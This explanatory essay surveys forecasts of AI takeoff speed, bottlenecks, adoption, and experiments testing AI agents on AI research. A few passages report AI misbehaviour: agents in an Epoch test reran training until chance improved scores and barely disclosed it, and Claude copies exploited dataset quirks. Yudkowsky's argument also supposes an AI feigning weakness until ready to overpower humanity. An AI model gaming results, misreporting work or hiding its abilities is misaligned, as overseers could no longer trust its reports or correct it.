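# Slow AI takeoff, and why scenario forecasts assume that developers coordinate

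## What do "takeoff" and "scenario forecast" mean?

A takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) about as capable as human experts to AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is usually called superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes years and has large, visible effects on the world before it ends. A fast takeoff takes about a year or less, with little transformation of the economy beforehand. The difference matters mostly because a slow takeoff gives people more time to respond. Legislatures can pass laws, and engineers can learn what goes wrong with one generation of systems before they build the next.

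No one has observed a takeoff, so every claim about its speed is a forecast. Some forecasters build mathematical models. Others write scenarios, which are detailed stories of one possible future. In some of these stories, the leading AI companies, or the American and Chinese governments, agree to slow down or to let others monitor their work. How seriously to take such an agreement as a prediction depends on what sort of forecast the story is and what its authors mean by "slow", since writers use both terms loosely.

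### Yardsticks for a takeoff

The classic definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom starts the clock when a machine reaches human-level intelligence and stops it at superintelligence. On this scale, as AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets it out, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, also gives Bostrom's formula for the speed of improvement:

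rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress speeds up whenever the effort grows faster than the difficulty, which could happen once AI supplies much of the effort.

Bostrom's bands are too broad for the current argument, which is mostly about takeoffs within the "moderate" one. That band includes both six months and six years, which would call for very different policies. The start and end points of a takeoff are also vague. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, points out that people often weaken the definition of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the common name for AI that can do almost everything a person can. Someone who counts a mild version as AGI dates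 the start of takeoff earlier and so forecasts a longer one, even if they expect the same events as everyone else.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test instead in *Arguments about fast takeoff*. A takeoff counts as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year the world economy needs about 23 years to double. The test is meant to capture whether weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful AI arrives. Christiano thinks it will have, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a fast takeoff, thinks it won't.

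Output is one possible measure of takeoff, but Planned Obsolescence prefers progress in physical technology. It measures how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics will make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months or less. On the slow view, AI has to automate the physical side of its own production first, so the signs show earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

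Another approach describes takeoff as a series of milestones instead of a single stretch. The most widely used series comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The plain-language meanings below follow AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and, for the second milestone, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The stricter tests come from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In these tests, compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI, and the calculations they perform. Research taste means skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

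| Milestone | Meaning | Test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's compute, it matches the whole human coding staff working without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI | Using 1% of the compute, it matches the research taste of a staff made up entirely of people as good as the top researcher |
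| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It stands twice as far above the best human as the best human stands above the median professional |

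The stretch from TED-AI to superintelligence is the closest match to Bostrom's takeoff, but the project often measures takeoff from AC, which makes its takeoffs look longer. The project has also changed its definitions. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defined an SAR as working 30 times faster than the best human researcher and running in 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. The newer definition only requires an SAR to match the best researchers' productivity, so a forecast date under one definition doesn't apply to the other.

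### Slow, continuous and late

A takeoff's speed, whether it includes sudden jumps, and how far off it is are three separate things, though people often take "slow" to mean without sudden jumps or far off. Simple arithmetic shows the difference.

Suppose that human workers produce 100 units of output a year and AI produces 1, and that AI output then grows smoothly, tenfold a year, with no breakthroughs. After three years AI produces 1,000 units a year, ten times human output. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test because total output first doubles within a single year, from 112.5 units to 225, as AI output rises from 12.5 to 125. Over the four years before that, the total had risen by only an eighth.

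Suppose instead that AI output only triples each year. Christiano worked through this case in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post arguing that AI could improve gradually and still hardly show up in economic statistics until late in the process. Here the first one-year doubling comes as AI goes from 100 units to 300. Four years before that doubling begins, AI was producing about 1 unit, so total output has already grown from roughly 101 to 200. Even a little growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. Both curves are equally smooth, and only the growth rate determines whether the takeoff counts as slow or fast. In the same reply, Christiano raised the chance of a fast takeoff by this test from 30% to between 40 and 50%, with most of that probability on cases near the boundary, and conceded that the answer may depend on how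 one values AI's own research work.

When a takeoff begins and how long it lasts are separate questions. The tenfold curve in the example would look the same whether it started in 2027 or 2047. Planned Obsolescence suggests that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon, followed by a very slow takeoff. Whether earlier takeoffs would be faster is disputed. They tend to be in the AI Futures Project's simulations, but Kokotajlo is not sure this is right, because a later takeoff would begin with far more compute already in place.

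A 2023 forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson is also both smooth and quick. He modelled the time from AI able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI able to do all of them. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's best guess was about three years, with superintelligence within a further year. Davidson was on the gradualist side of the debate, but his forecast was for what Bostrom would have called a moderate takeoff.

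### Slow by limits and slow by choice

A takeoff can be slow for technical and economic reasons, without any agreement between rival companies. Chips take time to manufacture, experiments take time to run, and good ideas may get harder to find. In some runs of the AI Futures Project's model, AI fully automates AI research, but progress still stalls short of superintelligence until more compute is available. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, gave a 30% chance that getting from AC to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. That leaves a 40% chance that it takes longer, and the considerations he cites are technical and economic.

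In a deliberate slowdown, by contrast, developers could go faster but don't, because companies or governments have decided against it. One company can make that decision alone, but it cannot slow the takeoff by much. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the leading developer's rivals are three to nine months behind. If only that leader stopped work, a rival would reach the same point within nine months and carry on. A slowdown lasting years therefore requires the rivals to stop too, by agreement or under compulsion, and if some of them are in another country, it requires an arrangement between states. The clearest example in the scenario literature is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a sequel to *AI 2027* in which a deal between the US and China delays superintelligence until 2040, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*.

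Even that slowdown involves rapid economic growth while superintelligence is still years away. According to Faster, Please!, real output in the same scenario grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037.

Evidence for one kind of slowness is not evidence for the other. A chip shortage, for example, is not evidence of whether the United States and China can reach an agreement. A forecaster who expects a fast takeoff for technical reasons may want a deliberate slowdown because of that expectation, as Lifland and Kokotajlo do.

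### Spread and adoption

People often use "diffusion" to mean either of two further processes, spread and adoption. Spread is the movement of a capability from the leading developer to other developers. The capability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a follower's model. *AI 2027* assumes a lag of three to nine months. Adoption is the use of existing AI by firms, governments and the public.

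AI capabilities and their adoption can advance at very different speeds. In an interview published by Faster, Please!, Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of the AI pioneer Demis Hassabis, describes a frontier accelerating "really, really fast" and a much slower rollout. He says AI is already very useful for writing code and is starting to be used in law and call centres, but has yet to change how most companies organise themselves. Davidson's model contains the same gap. As Astral Codex Ten explains, AI that "can automate" a job is clever enough to do it, but it still cannot fix a pipe until someone connects it to a robot.

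This distinction affects how takeoff is measured. Christiano's test depends heavily on adoption, since AI that nobody uses adds nothing to output, whereas a company could reach every milestone in secret. Spread matters more directly for coordination, because it determines how many developers would have to join an agreement.

### What a scenario forecasts

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* follows a planning tradition that long predates AI. It sets out five futures that differ on two key variables, one of which is whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth in capability. The Centre began with 25 parameters that might shape the course of AI, much as the oil company Shell and the UN's climate panel start their scenarios by listing underlying drivers. A set of scenarios like this is meant to cover a range of futures, so that planners can test a plan against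 each one.

*AI 2027* tells a single story with two alternative endings, and its aim is different. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess and say their goal is predictive accuracy. They wrote the first period, then the one that seemed to follow, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. Even a good guess of this kind is unlikely to come true in full. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening on time given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten happen on time is about 11%. Stories built from likely next steps also tend to place events too early, because they leave out delays that are each unlikely even though at least one is almost certain to occur.

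A probability forecast covers many possible outcomes, so the year in the title of *AI 2027* caused confusion. Most of its authors considered 2027 or 2028 the single most likely year (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% over the following decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the actual April 2025 medians for AGI as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

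In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had put back its "doom timeline", with superintelligence now due in 2034. The AI Futures Project objected that this compared an old mode, 2027, with the output of a new model run with Lifland's median settings. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. If a bare year is counted as its midpoint, as the project does, those are delays of about two and a half and three and a half years, well short of the seven years between 2027 and 2034. But by November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all thought that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

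That last forecast is conditional, meaning that it applies only if its stated condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", is met. Kokotajlo and Lifland also made a conditional estimate. Supposing that a superhuman coder, an older and more demanding version of the AC, arrived in March 2027, they got a median date for superintelligence of April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Christiano's recent numbers are conditional too. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, relays his estimate of a one in three chance, absent any slowing down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. If governments imposed a pause next month and the predicted systems did not appear, that would not prove any of these forecasts wrong. The forecasts also don't give the chance of a pause.

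A recommendation concerns what people should do, whether or not they are likely to do it. Kokotajlo and colleagues state in their foreword that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and they added the more hopeful of its two endings only after finishing the first. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". A plan can be good even if its writers doubt that anyone will follow it. The US-China agreement in *Plan A* is thus a proposal about what the two governments should do, and is not evidence that they will do it.

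## Why might takeoff be slow?

The main arguments for a slow takeoff concern technical and economic limits that would apply even if every developer went as fast as it could. Christiano made the best-known argument in 2018, based on how inventions usually arrive.

### Weaker versions come first

A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself, and Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact. If many people are trying to build the powerful version, somebody will therefore build the weaker one first, and it will already have transformed the world by the time the stronger one arrives. For the same reason, in the debate that Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises, he expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at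 it.

Christiano thinks history mostly supports him. Ships and chess programs improved gradually, and the British economy grew along a smooth curve right through the Industrial Revolution. The biggest exception he names is nuclear weapons. AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends for sudden jumps and found large, robust ones in ten, but it had picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, separately estimated the overall rate of such jumps at 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the figure for AI should be lower, perhaps 5%, partly because the atomic bomb drew on entirely new physics and he sees nothing comparable ahead in AI. Some of the jumps also mattered less than their size suggests. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells six times as high as anything people had launched before, but it had little military value.

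Yudkowsky replies that progress can be gradual on a graph and still take everyone by surprise. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. The jump from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor journal reporting a better benchmark score, while the jump from 66 to 200 changes society completely. The middle stages might also stay hidden. Regulators could keep useful AI, such as self-driving cars, off the market for years, so that it adds little to output before far more powerful AI exists. An AI that meant to overpower humanity would also have a reason to appear less capable until it was ready.

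He also doubts that the underlying progress will be gradual. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. AI might cross a similar threshold, or it might need a missing insight, as powered flight did before the Wright brothers.

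Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability. Chimpanzees could have been a few small changes away from doing science, and selection wouldn't have favoured those changes. AI companies, by contrast, want their systems to be useful and will take any easy improvement they can find. Yudkowsky counters that evolution selected humans for tasks like chipping hand-axes, not for science, yet the resulting brain was general enough to design a nuclear power station. Christiano's argument seems stronger for current AI, since companies sell each generation of models and look hard for ways to make the next one more useful. But a company can optimise for usefulness and still be surprised by the range of a more general system's abilities.

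Even if weaker versions come first, they may come only shortly before the stronger ones. About seven million years of intermediate stages separate humans from chimpanzees, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same proportion of AI's history, which began in the mid-1950s, is about one year. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a chimp-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so a takeoff on this pattern would count as fast by Christiano's test despite its intermediate stages.

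Christiano himself has always given a fast takeoff a substantial chance. His figure was 30% in 2018 and, according to Astral Codex Ten, about a third in 2022. Around early 2023, in his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised it to between 40 and 50%. He put the chance of the most abrupt scenarios, which he compared to teleportation, below 10%. His one-in-three estimate of November 2026 uses a different test, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier numbers.

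### The slowest link

AI research needs compute as well as researchers. Experiments use it, and testing many new algorithms requires a fresh training run. In the same reply, Christiano argued that doubling the number of researchers would not double their output, because the stock of computers grows more slowly and because two people can't do one person's work in half the time. He added that part of the current pace comes from rapidly rising investment, and that companies already spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars will find it hard to keep raising their spending as quickly.

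The general form of this argument is that a chain of tasks moves at the speed of its slowest link. Computer scientists use a formula for it known as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left alone + share sped up ÷ speed-up of that share)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly while people still do the rest at the old pace. The project now takes ten days, which is ten times as fast, and further improving the AI's part of the work can't speed it up any more.

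In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) use Amdahl's law to argue that making the parts of research that suit AI a hundred times faster might produce only a small speed-up overall. The result depends on how much of the work those parts make up. If they make up half, the formula gives an overall speed-up of just under two times. If they make up 90%, it gives about nine times, and nine years of progress in one year would be slow only compared with the most extreme forecasts.

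But AI may automate the remaining tenth too. Each reduction in the human share raises the maximum speedup, and the last few reductions raise it most.

| Share of the work that AI makes instant | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2x |
| 75% | 4x |
| 90% | 10x |
| 95% | 20x |
| 99% | 100x |

If AI takes over research tasks at a steady rate, research speeds up only modestly for a long time, then very sharply as the last tasks are automated. Tasks that AI can't yet do can therefore delay a takeoff without making it slow once it starts. For the takeoff itself to be slow, some of these tasks must remain hard to automate for years.

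Waiting for computers may limit how much AI can speed up research. A hypothetical project with six weeks of human work and four weeks of training runs would still take four weeks if AI made the human work instant, so it would be only two and a half times as fast. AI could shorten the wait by choosing better experiments or by learning as much from smaller ones, but how far better choices can make up for scarce compute is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, ask how much AI progress would accelerate if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. They find that the existing debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and think experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

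There may also be limits that nobody has noticed yet, because new constraints tend to show up only after older ones have gone. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people did not realise how much energy infrastructure data centres would need until companies had started spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

Christiano replied that takeoff might be slow because people and AI may remain complementary, producing more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. He gave a chance of perhaps 30% that one source of complementarity, the limited length of the tasks that AI can handle, would be enough to make takeoff unambiguously slow. But he also noted that only a small minority of people work on AI research, while almost all AI systems might, so progress could accelerate once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions.

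### Slow adoption

Takeoff might also be slow because people take a long time to put AI to use. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products, and they expect the full economic effects to take decades. They cite electrification as a precedent. Factories gained little from electric motors at first, because the large savings came only after owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work inside them. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

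Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise *AI 2040*, made a related point in July 2026. He accepts that measured capabilities have risen extremely fast but finds their effects on the world underwhelming. He thinks people who had seen today's benchmark scores ten or twenty years ago would have imagined a dramatically different society, perhaps one in which AI held enormous political power or had wiped out much office work. Anyone who predicts a sudden gain in AI's power should explain why the next decade won't bring the same gap between scores and effects. His median forecast is that in 10 to 20 years control over AI will matter about as much in geopolitics as control over the American or Chinese military does today, a pace he calls extremely rapid by historical standards.

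Ngo offers several guesses about the cause. Neural networks may rely more on memorisation than people do, so that high scores on familiar tasks give a false impression of how well they will do on others. The deployment process may have weak links. His favourite explanation is that many capable minds can work hard without making much collective progress. He argues that psychology has attracted plenty of clever people who passed difficult exams, yet has made little robust progress in understanding the mind over the last few decades. If AI researchers had the same trouble building on one another's work, a very large number of them might achieve surprisingly little. This last explanation applies to the speed of research as well as to adoption.

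Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that AI has added more to economic growth than he expected. He also counts the labs' use of AI to speed up their own research as a real-world effect, and probably the most important one. Ngo had already made an exception for revenue, so the first part of the reply only partly answers him. The point about internal use is stronger, because a lab can use a new model in its own research without persuading a customer or waiting for a regulator. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms does little to hold that research back.

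*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) suggests that companies trying to win the AI race concentrate on automating AI research, and for now have little reason to automate anything else except to raise capital or earn money. That would explain why programmers felt the effects of AI agents in 2025 when most other workers did not. It would also mean that this gap could close quickly if the labs turned to other work.

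Another objection to Ngo is that only some benchmark scores would have misled people in the past. One commenter on his essay imagined telling them that AI in mid-2026 could complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. They might then have predicted roughly the revenue that AI companies now earn from coding, which the commenter put at $100 billion. On this view, people went wrong about mathematics contests and exam questions because those tests were easier for AI than anyone expected. But the systems that pass them are also far more general than the exam-passing machines people would have pictured, and forecasters who misjudged what generality would bring last time could do so again.

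Christiano's test depends on adoption, so slow adoption can make a takeoff count as fast. If regulators are slow and laboratories are fast, as in Yudkowsky's example of self-driving cars, a fast takeoff could come with very little warning in the economic statistics. Christiano thought the biggest question was probably how large AI revenue would be before the most powerful systems arrived. He thought a slow takeoff very likely if revenue first reached tens of trillions of dollars, but was much less sure if it reached only tens or hundreds of billions.

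Research also depends partly on adoption, because revenue from customers helps pay for compute. If customers adopted AI so slowly that investors lost patience, research would slow down too.

### What faster coding has produced

Software is a good place to look for weak links, since programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what happened next.

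With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before and made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes to the code. They worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases. In a separate analysis of four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall but no rise in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

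They explain the pattern by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily AI output can take the place of human effort, is 0.25. A value of zero would mean that each is useless without a fixed amount of the other. For an illustration, give code and human review equal weight at one stage of production, and set both to 1 at the start. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

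output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of review stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by about 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern in different data covering 718 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and made 20% more commits. The number of tasks and projects the firms finished did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

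Both studies provide evidence about output and adoption in the wider software industry, where a product has to pass review, reach the market and find users. Neither measures the speed of AI research. A lab can learn whether a training method works by running an experiment, without releasing a product. But it may still face the same shortage of reviewers if AI produces more experiments and code than its staff can check.

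### Can AI agents do the research?

Experiments on AI research itself give more direct evidence about takeoff speed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The test used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of time on graphics processors, the chips that run AI, and no internet access.

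Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. The figure was 15% after adjusting for training time and excluding the part of the gain that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups. Such reports leave more work for humans, who have to check every result.

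Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, but they still didn't fully match its results. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. The test is relevant to research speed, but it covered only one invention and required the AI to work entirely on its own. An AI that fails such a test can still save human researchers a great deal of time.

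Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a broader task. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked them to write papers fit for a leading conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional compute for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which mean rejection.

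The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault without help. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, 9 had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the human authors' initial ideas. But their judgement after that was poor. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious ones within hours and never started over. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

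Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software gave much the same result. But this evidence comes from two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and they note that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. That may also help explain Fable 5's poor result in Epoch AI's test.

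The study bears on research speed only if frontier progress depends on this kind of open-ended research. Much of that progress may come from improving well-defined scores, and AI does far better at that. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on getting a strong model to learn from a weaker one. On a scale where 1 means the strong model reached its full ability, two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. The nine copies reached 0.97 after five more days and cost about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the winning method on one of its own production models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The copies had tended to exploit quirks of the small models and datasets they worked with.

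*An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares the easy improvements that AI agents find to the lowest fruit on a tree. It cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who let agents adjust the training code of a small language model. Their improvements were real but included changes to a few constants and even to the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. In the apple picking model, agents quickly use up the easy gains and then slow down. This would change if better agents could find the harder improvements, or if enough small gains added up to a more capable agent.

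OpenAI's internal records give some idea of how fast the human share of research is shrinking. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

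A doubling in completed tasks doesn't mean a doubling in research progress. Some of OpenAI's researchers complained that the agents lacked research taste and produced sloppy work that needed close checking before anyone tried it on a larger scale. Ideas have also come mostly from people. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers who worked on initial training credited every central idea to a human. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited all their ideas to people, though one researcher OpenAI interviewed had no confidence that the human lead would last much longer, according to Infobae.

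## Why might takeoff be fast?

The main argument for a fast takeoff is that AI can do AI research. If a company hands part of its coding and experiments to its own models, the next model arrives sooner and can do more of the work, so the one after that arrives sooner still. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build its successor.

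But the loop doesn't have to speed up. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, and AI's help might only make up for the added difficulty.

### The condition for acceleration

In a worked example quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Davidson supposes that 20,000 good researchers work on AI software, and that its efficiency, meaning how much a system can do with a given amount of compute, doubles every two years. Each doubling then takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes that by the time AGI arrives, a doubling will take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But training an AI takes far more compute than running it. On his figures, a tenth of the compute that trained the AGI could run 100 million copies of it, each as productive as a human researcher. Dividing 4 million researcher-years among 100 million copies gives about two weeks for the next doubling,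 though Davidson puts it at about a month.

After that doubling, the same chips can run twice as many copies. The following doubling will also be harder, and a single number, usually written r, describes how much harder:

software efficiency ∝ (total research effort so far)^r

So r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. This gives

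time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

The loop accelerates only if r is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month, as in Davidson's example. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
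|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 85 years |
| 0.8 | Takes 19% longer | 25 months |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 10 months |
| 1.5 | Takes 21% less time | 4.4 months |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | 3.3 months |

A takeoff can therefore be fast without accelerating, if the first doubling is quick enough. At r = 1, the thousandfold gain still takes less than a year. These simplified calculations assume that AI researchers never have to wait for compute to run their experiments. They also assume that r stays constant as the software improves, although it must eventually fall as software approaches the limits of what the chips can do.

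Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI used past records of several kinds of software to estimate r, and got a value somewhat below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a best guess of about 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both a loop that quickly fades and one that would run its course within months. The historical records come from years when researchers had more and more compute for experiments, which may account for some of the progress. If so, the true r for research effort alone is lower.

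### Davidson's 2023 forecast

Davidson's full model added investment and chip production to the software loop. It ranked AI systems by the "effective compute" needed to train them, which is compute adjusted for improvements in software. GPT-4 took about 10^24 calculations, and an earlier forecast put human-level AI at about 10^35. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson estimated from a mix of rough considerations that going from AI able to do 20% of jobs to AI able to do all of them would take between ten and a billion times more effective compute, most likely about ten thousand times more.

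In the model, AI helps close this gap in two ways. Impressive demonstrations persuade investors to pay for larger training runs, and AI increasingly does the research on software and chips itself. Davidson allowed for bottlenecks with a formula similar to the one Demirer and colleagues later applied to programmers, but he assumed much weaker ones. If AI and the scarce input have equal weight, unlimited AI labour could multiply output by four under his assumption, but raise it by only 26% under theirs. Much of the disagreement between fast and slow forecasts comes from assumptions like these, and neither figure comes from research in which AI does most of the work.

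In the median run of Davidson's model, AI went from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in three years, reaching that point in 2043. Davidson expected the last step, to superintelligence, to be quick because software efficiency was already doubling about once a year and AGI would multiply the research effort on it more than tenfold. When Astral Codex Ten tried other settings, the dates changed easily. The explosive growth was harder to remove, though it disappeared with very strong bottlenecks and with the model's own "conservative" settings.

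Some of these inputs soon looked too cautious. Davidson had guessed that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034. A later review by Scott Alexander, quoted by a commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that Davidson and Cotra were close on spending and the price of compute but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was 200% a year instead of 30%. Other things being equal, faster algorithmic progress makes AGI arrive earlier and shortens the time AI takes to go from 20% of jobs to 100%.

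### Coding, then research taste

The AI Futures Project's model follows research at a single leading company through three stages. In the first, AI automates more and more coding, until the company has an automated coder (AC). In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best people and the company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the third, AI does all the research, so every improvement in AI directly improves the researchers.

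Research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, gets its own stage because it can make up for a shortage of compute. In August 2026 Lifland estimated that a top researcher learns about four times as much as a median one from the same compute. An AI that improved from median to top taste would therefore speed up research considerably even if the company bought no more chips.

That month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also added something the model had left out, the time it takes to retrain an AI with a newly discovered algorithm. If discoveries come every week but a training run lasts months, the AIs doing the research always run on older algorithms. Simulating the training runs made the model's takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely.

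The correction made the model's builders wonder what else they had missed, so Brendan Halstead now gives a quarter of his simulated takeoffs a minimum length of six months, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another. But he and Lifland also adjust toward faster takeoffs, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead thinks including that help would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

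### How soon could AI automate coding?

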